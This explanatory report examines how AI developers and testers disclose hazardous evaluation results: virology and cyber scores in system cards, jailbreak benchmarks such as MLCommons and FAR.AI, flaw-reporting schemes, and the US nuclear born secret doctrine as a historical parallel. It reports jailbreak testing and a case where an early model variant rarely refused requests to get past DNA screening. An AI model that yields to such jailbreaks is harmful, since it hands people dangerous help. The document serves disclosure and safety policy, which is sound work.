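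Google DeepMind's practice is harder to compare with these cards. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is about a year older than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card and applies a framework that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information together, along with cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation. The framework depends on "critical capability levels", which *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections.

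### Cybersecurity in recent system cards

Anthropic's September card reports results on four cybersecurity tests: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all of them. Anthropic also reports how well the safeguards on Fable 5.1, the public version, withstood attacks. It had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but it set the filters to block some harmless requests to leave a margin for error.

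OpenAI makes its strongest public statement about cyber risk in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model as the company's first to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to extracts in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI later placed both GPT-6.2 models at the same level in cybersecurity and at the lower "High" level in biology and chemistry.

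Google DeepMind also has an alert threshold below its critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level, according to a summary in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Reporting on both thresholds gives outsiders a little more information than a single yes or no, without revealing anything about the tests.

The most convincing evidence for a claim like OpenAI's would be a list of the flaws the model had found. But a developer usually publishes the card on the day it releases the model, when some of those flaws may still be unfixed. It could add the list later, once publishing it is safe. OpenAI updated the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in September 2026, mostly to clarify or correct results and to add related products, and it could add withheld cyber details the same way.

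### The Virology Capabilities Test

Anthropic took its virology questions from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The test's developers, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, keep the questions private. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the 279 questions, which cover laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong. Of these, 172 require the model to interpret an image. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures practical knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack.

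Models now score far higher than human experts on the VCT. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on December 2, gives GPT-6.2 Astra a score of about 61%, compared with 21.6% for experts and about three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra's score. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, SecureBio's revised version, which makes it harder to find the right answer by a shortcut. Shortcuts in the old questions therefore probably do not explain its result.

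Small differences between published VCT scores are unreliable, though. SecureBio leaves out questions that a model refuses to answer, so its figure shows what the model knows rather than what a member of the public could get from it. The Beam report covers only the 107 questions without images, on which experts scored 21.1%. Anthropic recently changed how it runs the test, and the change reversed the order of two of its models:

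| Model | Score with the old method | Score with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | 59% |

Mythos 5.1 scored 58% with the new method. Anthropic did not think these differences reflected any real change in the models' ability to help with weapons. The gap of more than 30 points between the models and the experts is much stronger evidence of a real difference.

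The questions contain nothing explicitly hazardous, but keeping them private helps keep the test valid. Hazard is also a reason to withhold them, though a weaker one than it would be for a test about weapons. Beginners often lack practical advice on rescuing a failed experiment, and the same advice can help a vaccine laboratory or an attacker.

The hazard is clearer for a related benchmark, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. It contains similar practical questions about pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. Even a list of these pathogens could draw an attacker's attention to them.

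Keeping the VCT secret also prevents outside virologists from checking the whole test for ambiguous questions or wrong answers. They have to trust the reviewers or find an evaluator with access.

### What one published result can tell a reader

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology planning tasks, above Anthropic's threshold of 0.80. The tasks, which Anthropic developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, involve designing a complex process for acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic refers readers to its earlier system cards for fuller descriptions.

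From the September card, a reader can conclude that:

- The model passed Anthropic's own threshold on both tasks, though only just on the first.
- Anthropic took the results as support for its view that the model may have crossed CB-1. It did not rely on them alone.
- The company applied its CB-1 protections, including filters that check requests and answers as people use the model.

The same reader cannot conclude that:

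- **The model completed 81% of a weapon.** The score is for a plan, and nobody in this test had to carry out laboratory work.
- **The missing 19% was unimportant.** Suppose a plan has ten steps and each is worth a tenth of the marks. Two plans could both score 0.8, one with small mistakes in the record-keeping and the other with two errors that would stop the project. Only the grading criteria could tell the reader which was closer to the model's plan.
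- **The model did better than people.** Anthropic gives no human score beside these two results, as it does for the VCT.
- **A score of 0.80 marks a real change in danger.** Anthropic does not explain in this part of the card why it chose that number.
- **The released model would score the same.** Anthropic states in its summary that it ran the tests on the final version of Mythos 5.1, but later explains that several scores on the CB-1 tests came from the earlier helpful-only version. It does not identify which version produced these two.

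Anthropic has good reason to withhold the tasks and the detailed grading criteria, because they are hazardous. It also leaves out a human score, an explanation of the threshold and the version of the model. These would help readers without helping anyone acquire a pathogen.

### The STREAM reporting standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a standard for how developers should report chemical and biological tests in system cards, to help close gaps like these. The name stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". The standard's first version is a checklist of 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. Developers can use it to write a card, and outsiders can use it to assess one.

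McCaslin and colleagues were responding to reports that often gave third parties too little information to judge the quality of a test. The Forum's tiers start from the opposite concern, that a developer could publish enough to help an attacker. The two approaches conflict only partly, because much of what a reader needs is not hazardous. A developer can explain who graded the answers and how often the graders agreed without publishing the answers. It can also show the style of a question with a harmless example, as the Forum recommends.

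Openness and safety still conflict when the quality of a test depends on its content. Only someone who has read the tasks can judge whether they resemble the difficult parts of a real attack, and filling in more of a public checklist cannot settle that. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three system cards from spring 2025 with STREAM, notes that several developers already share many details with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes. Specialists there can check the hazardous parts. More public detail would let a wider range of experts suggest better methods.

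The three system cards predate STREAM, so their developers could not have followed it. STREAM's first version also covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, not cybersecurity ones.

### Patches and pathogens

The cyber test Firefox 147 is named after a version of the web browser. Once the browser's maker has fixed a flaw and users have installed the new version, a description of the flaw is much less useful to attackers. Defenders can still use it to check the repair and look for the same mistake elsewhere. Coordinated disclosure can therefore end in full publication.

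A developer that withholds a biological finding has no obvious date on which to release it, because the human body cannot be patched like software. If a test reveals a way to make a pathogen more dangerous, the information will probably still be true in ten years. Vaccines and treatments can reduce the harm, but they take time to develop and may not reach everyone. As with GPT-2, there may also be no single organisation to warn.

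Anthropic also treats the two fields differently in what it lets people use its models for. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, because finding a flaw is the first step in fixing it. But Anthropic restricts the model's help with biology research that an attacker could also use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) also advises companies to consider how much their models help defenders, since many cyber abilities are useful to both attackers and defenders.

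Both fields have exceptions. Many organisations are slow to install updates, and a flaw in something as widespread as cryptography can take years to remove. A general method for getting a model to find flaws stays useful after any one flaw is fixed, so a developer could publish details of a repaired flaw and still have reason to withhold the method.

Developers can repair a model's biological safeguards, even though they cannot change the underlying science. SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's separate biological filters turned off. The variant refused only 2.1% of requests for help getting past DNA screening, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. SecureBio published the problem and the refusal rates about two weeks after the model's release.

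The Forum recommends something close to this for a specific weakness in a model. Testers may share the weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. SecureBio could tell the public that the safeguard had failed without explaining how to get past DNA screening.

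## How much do researchers publish about jailbreak methods?

People who find jailbreaks often have nobody to tell, or no complete fix to wait for, unlike SecureBio with GPT-6.2 Astra. They disagree about how much to publish, and so do professional model-testing organisations.

### Why jailbreaks fit coordinated disclosure badly

Coordinated disclosure suits ordinary software because, as Shevlane and Dafoe explain, the maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically.

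A developer that learns of a jailbreak may fix only part of the problem. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, quote Google's explanation that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, are more optimistic because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. They could both be right, since a developer can block the class it knows about without knowing how many others remain. This makes it hard to say when a jailbreak is fixed and safe to publish.

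The same method may also work on several companies' models. If one company fixes its model and announces how, it exposes the others. With an open-weight model, no fix can reach the copies that people have already downloaded, so delaying publication doesn't protect anyone who depends on those copies.

Companies have mostly left jailbreaks out of their security programmes. Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting security flaws of any kind. Jailbreaks came up 11 times in the policies, and only three companies accepted reports of them. By contrast, all nine policies that listed unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it.

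### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops tests for AI, published version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first worded plainly and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. MLCommons calls this difference of 7.57 percentage points the "resilience gap".

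MLCommons judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause, rather than the typical harm, because nobody can take back a published result.

| Evidence | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Overall grade and resilience gap | A result for each named model |
| Results for each type of harm, such as violent crime or hate | One average across all eight models |
| Results for each category of attack | One average across all eight models |
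| The particular attacks, the rewritten prompts and the code | Nothing |
| The automated judge that classified the answers | Its stages, scoring rules and error rates, but not the models, instructions or thresholds it uses |

MLCommons withholds the attacks because they are hazardous and because developers could train their models to resist those particular prompts. It withholds the details of the judge only because developers could tune a model to score well with it.

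None of the attacks was new. MLCommons took them from academic papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and took the plain requests from a set that is already public. But it also tested different versions of each attack on three models and kept the versions that succeeded most often. Its final list would therefore save an attacker a long search through the literature, which makes the list an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. MLCommons reveals a little of this information by publishing averages for named categories of attack. The most successful category produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, while four others stayed below 15%.

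A buyer might want to know how one model handles one type of harm. A member organisation suggested that MLCommons publish such results only with margins of error, and MLCommons agreed. Version 1.0 could not supply these margins because it had only 24 requests for each type of harm, and its judge gave only a verdict of safe or unsafe, with no measure of confidence.

The judge also made many mistakes, missing 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagging 37.9% of the safe ones among answers that people had labelled. These error rates cannot apply to the benchmark as a whole, because flagging 37.9% of all safe answers would have made the average unsafe rate at least 37.9%, about twice what MLCommons reported. Readers therefore cannot use them to work out how wrong any one model's score might be.

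MLCommons was right to hold these results back, though the reason is their uncertain accuracy rather than any hazard. It plans to publish them for most types of harm once it can give margins of error. For weapons that could kill large numbers of people, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than an average across models. It considered child sexual exploitation just as carefully but decided in favour of publishing results for each model, because child-safety experts said these would help the organisations that respond to such abuse.

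MLCommons keeps the full record, including prompts, answers and human labels, for authorised auditors and trusted researchers to examine under controlled conditions. So far a member of the consortium has reviewed the attack code, but an outside reviewer would be more convincing.

MLCommons gave the models' developers 14 days' notice. Under its rules, they could refuse publication only if a model's licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. Two weeks would be a short time to repair a model, and a repair would not reach copies already downloaded, so the notice mainly gave developers a chance to object. MLCommons also sent preliminary results and its disclosure plan to members of its working group and outside experts.

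MLCommons tested only open-weight models, partly to keep its prompts secret. It has less control over who keeps prompts sent to a company's servers. Some companies' terms may also forbid this kind of testing. The benchmark therefore has no results for the closed models that many people use.

### What others chose to publish

JailbreakBench is a 2024 test whose creators published successful jailbreak prompts and required people who submitted new attacks to do the same. They shared the prompts and results with leading AI companies before publication, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). The creators argued that the code for most attacks was already public, and that model developers could use the prompts to train safer models.

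In October 2025, MLCommons reported that 35 of 39 text models received lower grades under attack in version 0.5 of its benchmark, but its results page listed them under labels such as "De-Identified System 12" instead of their names. The public could see that the problem was widespread but couldn't use the results to choose a safer model. Version 1.0 improved on this by naming the models.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, went further in August 2026. The public version of its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) leaves out details of successful jailbreaks that might help someone misuse a model. FAR.AI gave AI companies the full version before publication so they could correct errors and improve their defences. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers can request it. FAR.AI did publish each named model's results, from a test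 that covered only weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every jailbreak in the test, and FAR.AI named two other models that did not. MLCommons does not expect to publish comparable results for weapons of mass harm.

Warning companies before publishing works best when they want to act. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a privacy flaw rather than a jailbreak. The researchers reported the flaw to 28 AI providers in June 2025 and waited until November to publish. By then OpenAI, Mistral AI, xAI and Microsoft had added defences, some other providers had declined to, and several had never replied. The delay helped users of the four companies that acted, and publication meant the other providers could not keep the flaw quiet indefinitely.

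Researchers who withhold an attack may have reasons other than preventing harm. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that can hack computer systems and found that half released their code or prompts. Of the 27 that did, 19 acknowledged that the work could be misused, compared with 12 of the 27 that did not. Some of the researchers who withheld their code and prompts probably had ordinary reasons, such as unfinished code or a wish to stay ahead of other researchers.

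### Proposals for reporting flaws

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The paper found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors, even those whose models might have the same flaw, so someone who found a jailbreak that worked on five companies' models might have to fill in five different forms.

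FLARE-AI is a single form meant to replace this work. It has six required fields and accepts any kind of flaw, following a 2025 paper by Longpre and others. The person reporting a flaw chooses who receives the report. The options include developers, databases and CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. The service keeps no central copy, because a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

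A shared form makes reports easier to deliver, but recipients can still ignore them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported to xAI a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, and received only an automatic reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who is FAR.AI's chief executive, also object to the confidentiality agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic require in their reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to discuss a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it. Because such secrecy has no end date, it can continue to shield a company's reputation long after the public has stopped benefiting from it.

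Anthropic has looser rules for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report one without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The company set up this programme after a disputed jailbreak led the US government to cut off access to Fable 5 in June 2026.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to limit confidentiality to harmful outputs and full prompts. Researchers could then describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or an agreed period had passed, and could tell governments and other affected companies sooner. Eventually, an independent organisation modelled on CERT/CC would:

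- receive reports all year and grade their severity
- warn every affected developer at the same time
- set a limited period of secrecy
- publish how many jailbreaks people had found in each model and how long the fixes took.

The last item would be especially useful to the public, and it would tell attackers little beyond roughly which companies are slow. The plan is less complete for open-weight models. A period of secrecy normally gives a company time to protect its users, but for these models the organisation would need some other basis for choosing when that period ends.

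Grading severity would also require an agreed scale. Anthropic has published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. According to Quartz (2026), the scale covers how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it helps with, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how easily others could discover it. IT Brief gives the draft's example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before it was known would have been very serious, but finding it today would add nothing because ordinary scanning tools can do so. Researchers could also use this kind of assessment to decide when a jailbreak no longer needs to be kept secret, provided that someone repeats the assessment from time to time.

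Researchers who test safeguards have to ask a model for harmful material, which usually breaks the developer's terms of use. A "safe harbour" is a promise not to take legal action against people who do such testing in good faith and follow certain rules. Longpre and colleagues consider this protection essential. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI flaws, but in only 18% of those that did not. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that even these clauses may not clearly apply to jailbreaks, because many companies exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. A company could easily fix this by naming jailbreak research in the clause.

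### The case for publishing more

People who favour openness can point out that many jailbreakers already post their discoveries on social media. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to use jailbreaks. FAR.AI found tens to hundreds of broad jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Secrecy among careful researchers does not stop such attackers, and it may leave defenders with fewer examples to learn from.

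Maple and colleagues reply that exact prompts and ready-made code can still make misuse easier, even if the underlying ideas are public. They also argue that publishing a test can make its results less reliable, because developers can train for it. Both replies are persuasive about prompts and code. Defenders who need these can get them through managed access, such as FAR.AI's arrangement, although a small company or an unknown researcher may find it harder to qualify.

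Neither reply is a strong reason to withhold results. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two open-weight models for a patient service and worries most about answers on suicide and self-harm. MLCommons can give it an overall grade for each model and an average self-harm score across all eight models, but the model with the better grade could be the worse one on self-harm. A reliable self-harm figure for each model would help the hospital choose without showing it any jailbreaks, and MLCommons intends to provide these figures when its measurements are good enough.

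Results about weapons are a harder case, because a ranking could show an attacker which model to try first. But an attacker can download several open-weight models and test them privately, while most buyers lack the skill to do so. Whether a ranking would help attackers or defenders more depends on who could get the same information without it. FAR.AI and MLCommons have so far judged this differently.

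## How does the born secret doctrine work?

Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it until the government declassifies it. No one has to decide to classify it, whereas AI researchers who withhold a jailbreak choose to do so. Before this "born secret" doctrine existed, physicists tried to keep the same kind of information secret by agreement.

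### The physicists' secrecy of 1939 and 1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began to worry about nuclear explosives in 1933, before anyone knew that a uranium atom could split. He patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with each other. Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and that they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

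Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that neutrons split uranium. If each split released enough new neutrons, those neutrons could split more atoms and start a chain reaction. Szilard, by then in New York, urged Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep research on this secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi wanted to play down the possibility of a chain reaction because he considered it unlikely, while Szilard wanted to assume it was real and prepare for it.

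In March 1939 the Columbia physicists found that each split nucleus released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction seem barely possible. German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia while the physicists were finishing their papers. Fermi still disliked secrecy, but he accepted the majority's view and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay publication.

Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled Frédéric Joliot-Curie's laboratory in Paris to propose that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but that the journals not print them until it was safe. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his reservations. The French, who had already published one important result, refused. They doubted that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact, particularly one that seemed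 to come from two refugees rather than from Fermi or Bohr. They also feared losing credit, and with it the money for research on nuclear power. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, the self-censorship had largely collapsed at this point.

Physicists' voluntary secrecy revived in 1940. In February, Szilard withheld one of his own papers. That spring, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon was a suitable moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor, but did not publish the measurement. Louis Turner of Princeton withheld a paper on making plutonium. In June, the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review papers on fission before publication. The committee sent the sensitive ones to a small number of researchers and promised the authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original date. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic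 Energy Act*, stresses that the scientists did all this without pressure from the government.

The secrecy still had gaps. Shortly after Turner withdrew his paper, *Physical Review* published a report from Berkeley that contained a clue to the use of plutonium, and the British embassy protested. The absence of papers also became an attention hazard when a Soviet nuclear physicist noticed that American journals had almost stopped printing articles on the atomic nucleus and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

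Historians disagree about how much the unpublished carbon measurement mattered. In Quist's account, German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong, and gave up on graphite, a form of carbon. They turned to heavy water but never had enough of it. If they had seen the American result, they might have gone back to graphite.

Park, Herzele and Koeth question this story in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024). They found that the Americans and the Germans had both used an incorrect figure for how carbon scatters neutrons, which made everyone's wartime data less reliable. They argue that Germany deliberately rejected graphite because of shortages and wartime priorities, and that the American advantage came more from a supply of pure coke, the raw material for graphite, than from better physics. If they are right, the American paper would have given the Germans a correct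 conclusion that they could not easily act on.

*New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes the middle position that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project but may have made little difference, because that project was far behind for unrelated reasons. This seems the fairest reading. Szilard could not have known in 1940 how badly the German project would go, so withholding the measurement was a sensible precaution even if Germany would have failed anyway.

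### What the law makes secret

After the war, Congress kept much of the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the army's programme to build the atomic bomb. An early draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have left basic science unrestricted and restricted only "related technical information". Congress could not find a workable boundary between the two. News of Soviet espionage arrived while it was debating the bill, and the final version restricted both.

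The Act created a legal category called Restricted Data. Under the 1954 version, which replaced the first Act and is still in force, the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines the category as all information concerning:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy.

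Information leaves the category when the government declassifies it or transfers it to another one. The Department of Energy now has most of the powers over this information that the Act originally gave to the Atomic Energy Commission.

The definition depends on the subject of the information and makes no exception for private work. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) gives the example of a citizen who thinks of a weapon design and scribbles it on a napkin, which the government could in theory claim. Quist points out that someone without a security clearance could even create Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it. The Act also implies that information from foreign nuclear programmes is Restricted Data.

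Congress had practical reasons for such a broad rule. In 1946 the government controlled everything from uranium mining to the finished weapon, so almost all of this information came from its own laboratories. The government later said in a court brief that Congress also wanted to stop a sensitive discovery from spreading before officials had time to assess it.

Under ordinary classification, information becomes classified only when an authorised official decides that it should be, under rules the president sets by executive order. The information must also belong to the government, come from work by or for the government, or be under its control. A private engineer who invents a better missile on her own therefore doesn't have to keep it secret under this system. According to Secrecy News, the only law besides the Atomic Energy Act under which the government claims national security controls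 over private information is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which covers patents.

### How information stops being secret

The main decision about Restricted Data is whether to declassify it. The U.S. Code requires the government to declassify whatever it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security", and to keep the rest under continuous review. The 1946 test was stricter because officials had to find that publication would not harm security at all. The change to "undue risk" allowed them to accept some danger in return for benefits such as a nuclear power industry.

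Much information has been released this way. The Department of Energy reports that releases up to the mid-1950s mainly covered basic science, and that commercial uses of atomic energy followed. The Cold War limited releases about weapons and isotope separation in the 1970s and 1980s. The department reviewed its policy after the Soviet Union fell.

In practice, officials also decide at the start whether to classify new information. Under the rules in force in August 2026, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, they can classify it only if it fits the definition and its release would pose an undue risk. The department's director of classification considers seven criteria, including whether knowledgeable people already know it, whether it would help a terrorist or a hostile state, and whether publishing it would benefit public discussion. The director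 cannot classify the information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy.

These rules also presume that basic science, including mathematics and biology, is open and that detailed weapon designs are secret. Officials may not use the category to hide mistakes, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. People with access can challenge a classification and should get a first response within 60 days. Anyone else may propose that the department declassify information.

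Quist doubted that the Act allows this much discretion. He was writing about an earlier version of the rules, but the problem remains. If information is secret from birth, an official can recognise that it is secret or declassify it, but cannot decide that it was never secret. The difference matters most to someone outside the government with a new idea. Sharing the idea may already be a crime under the doctrine, even though no official has yet found it to be Restricted Data under the rules.

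### Penalties and court orders

The U.S. Code sets different penalties according to who acts and what they intend or have reason to believe.

| Who | Act | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Disclosing Restricted Data | Intends to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison |
| Anyone | Acquiring it | The same intent | Life in prison |
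| Anyone | Disclosing it | Has reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | 10 years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
| Current or former officials, soldiers, contractors and licensees | Knowingly giving it to an unauthorised person | Knows, or has reason to believe, that it is Restricted Data and the person is unauthorised | A $12,500 fine |

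The ten-year offence poses the greatest risk to a scientist or journalist, because prosecutors need not prove any wish to cause harm. Insiders can commit the lesser offence even if they have no reason to expect harm. All of these provisions punish passing an idea on, so simply having one is not a crime.

The government can also act before publication. If it judges that someone is about to break the Act, the Attorney General may ask a court for an order to stop them. An order that stops speech in advance is called a prior restraint, and American courts presume such orders are unconstitutional.

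### United States v. Progressive

The government tested this power in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had used unclassified sources to work out how a hydrogen bomb works. He planned to publish his findings in *The Progressive*, a political magazine, as "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". On March 9 Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication, and on March 28 he heard both sides.

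The government argued that the article contained some ideas nobody had published before. It also argued more broadly that public facts can endanger national security when someone selects and combines them. By this reasoning, Morland's ability to write the article did not show that the secret was available to everyone. The physicist Hans Bethe supported the government in a sworn statement. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission had made *Scientific American* cut several sentences from Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine destroyed 3,000 printed copies.

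*The Progressive* replied that any diligent person could find the information and that other countries already had it or could get it. Its editor, Erwin Knoll, believed publication would show the public how little security such secrecy provided.

James Goodale, a press lawyer and an executive of the New York Times Company, attacked the theory in *‘Born Classified’* (1979), published five days before the hearing. He pointed out that every invention combines existing facts, so under the government's argument it could claim any new idea about atomic weapons. He also doubted that the Act covered the press. It forbids people to "communicate" Restricted Data but does not mention publishing, and in 1971 the courts had distinguished "communicate" from "publish" when the government tried to stop newspapers printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

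Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, sided with the government. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he found ideas in it that he could not find in public sources, and thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He recalled that French physicists in the 1930s had overlooked a basic feature of chain reactions, and that for about a year no other nuclear physicist had noticed. He also pointed out that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb, by his count 26 years after the first American test.

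Warren's decisive argument was the "disparity of risk". A higher court could later correct him if he wrongly stopped the article, but wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war, which nobody could reverse. He also saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. He distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers case because those papers were historical and no specific law had authorised an order against the newspapers.

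This reasoning is persuasive about how large the harm could be, but it gives too little weight to probability. Almost any restriction looks justified if a judge compares the loss of an article with the end of civilisation. Warren needed to know how much time the article would save another country, and the experts disagreed. He had considered appointing his own panel, but decided this would only add more opinions.

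The Federation of American Scientists had urged an out-of-court settlement and warned that other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, might one day raise the same problem. Warren offered the parties five mediators, but the case continued, and he signed a preliminary injunction to last until a full trial. According to *U.S. v. The Progressive*, the injunction covered any information in the article that the Secretary of Energy designated as Restricted Data, so the Secretary would decide what the magazine could not print.

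The secret came out while the case was still in court. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, a government research centre, wrote to Senator John Glenn listing public sources that revealed it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a member of the public, then described the secret in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. One newspaper published his letter and several others threatened to. According to Middle Tennessee State University, when *The Progressive* asked Warren to lift his order, he replied in a classified opinion, so the magazine's side could not read it.

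The government dropped its case, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed it on October 1. *The Progressive* ran the article on the cover of its November issue.

No higher court ever ruled on whether the born secret doctrine violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Warren's order was a preliminary decision by one trial judge and does not bind other courts. The case also left the government's claim about combined facts unresolved. Hansen and the Argonne physicists showed that Morland was not the only person who could identify the important sources, but unlike him, they knew from the government's lawsuit that there was something to find.

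Goodale noted that the government's theory would also have covered John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who used only public information to design an atomic bomb on paper in the 1970s. The government treated his finished paper as classified. The design posed less danger than the publicity suggested, because a bomb-maker would still have needed plutonium. Phillips wanted to show that the government should guard plutonium more carefully for that reason.

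### Secrets from private companies

The government usually enforces the doctrine without going to court. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission asked four companies to stop their private research on gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. All four complied. *The Progressive* remains the only private party the government has taken to court for refusing such a request.

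In 1998, after public interest groups objected to the classification of private work, the Department of Energy limited its own power to classify privately generated information. Only the secretary or deputy secretary can now do so, and only in writing. The department must also publish a notice, though the notice need not describe the information.

The department first used this procedure on June 26, 2001, for a process called SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation). An Australian company had developed it to enrich uranium, and the American company USEC had acquired it. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, which makes the uranium useful as reactor fuel and, at much higher levels, in bombs. Officials classified parts of the process because it could serve both purposes.

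The owners of SILEX did not object to its classification. Secrecy News called the decision a "highly unusual infringement on freedom of speech", but it may have harmed the companies little, since they had commercial reasons to keep the details from competitors. Such secrecy would be much harder on an academic whose career depends on publishing. Classification also did not settle whether anyone should build the technology. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) was among the groups that later opposed SILEX because it could help nuclear weapons spread.

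Research on gaseous diffusion and gas centrifuges, which are established enrichment methods, is restricted from the start. Scientists may work openly on other methods until these show a "reasonable potential" for separating practical quantities, at which point the research becomes classified.

The Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group's *Report of the Nuclear Materials Production Working Group* (1997), part of an Energy Department review, describes a method as practical if it can produce enough material for at least one critical mass, the minimum that sustains a chain reaction, in about a year. A university team that separates a few millionths of a gram with a new laser can publish the experiment. If the team then designs a plant that could produce a critical mass in a year, the design is Restricted Data.

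The working group recommended keeping this policy. It protects useful laboratory science and saves officials from reviewing hundreds of ideas that will never work. It also avoids giving weak ideas credibility, since classifying a proposal shows that the government takes it seriously. But by the time a method shows promise, its inventors may have published much of what a rival needs to continue the work.

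### What the secrecy has cost

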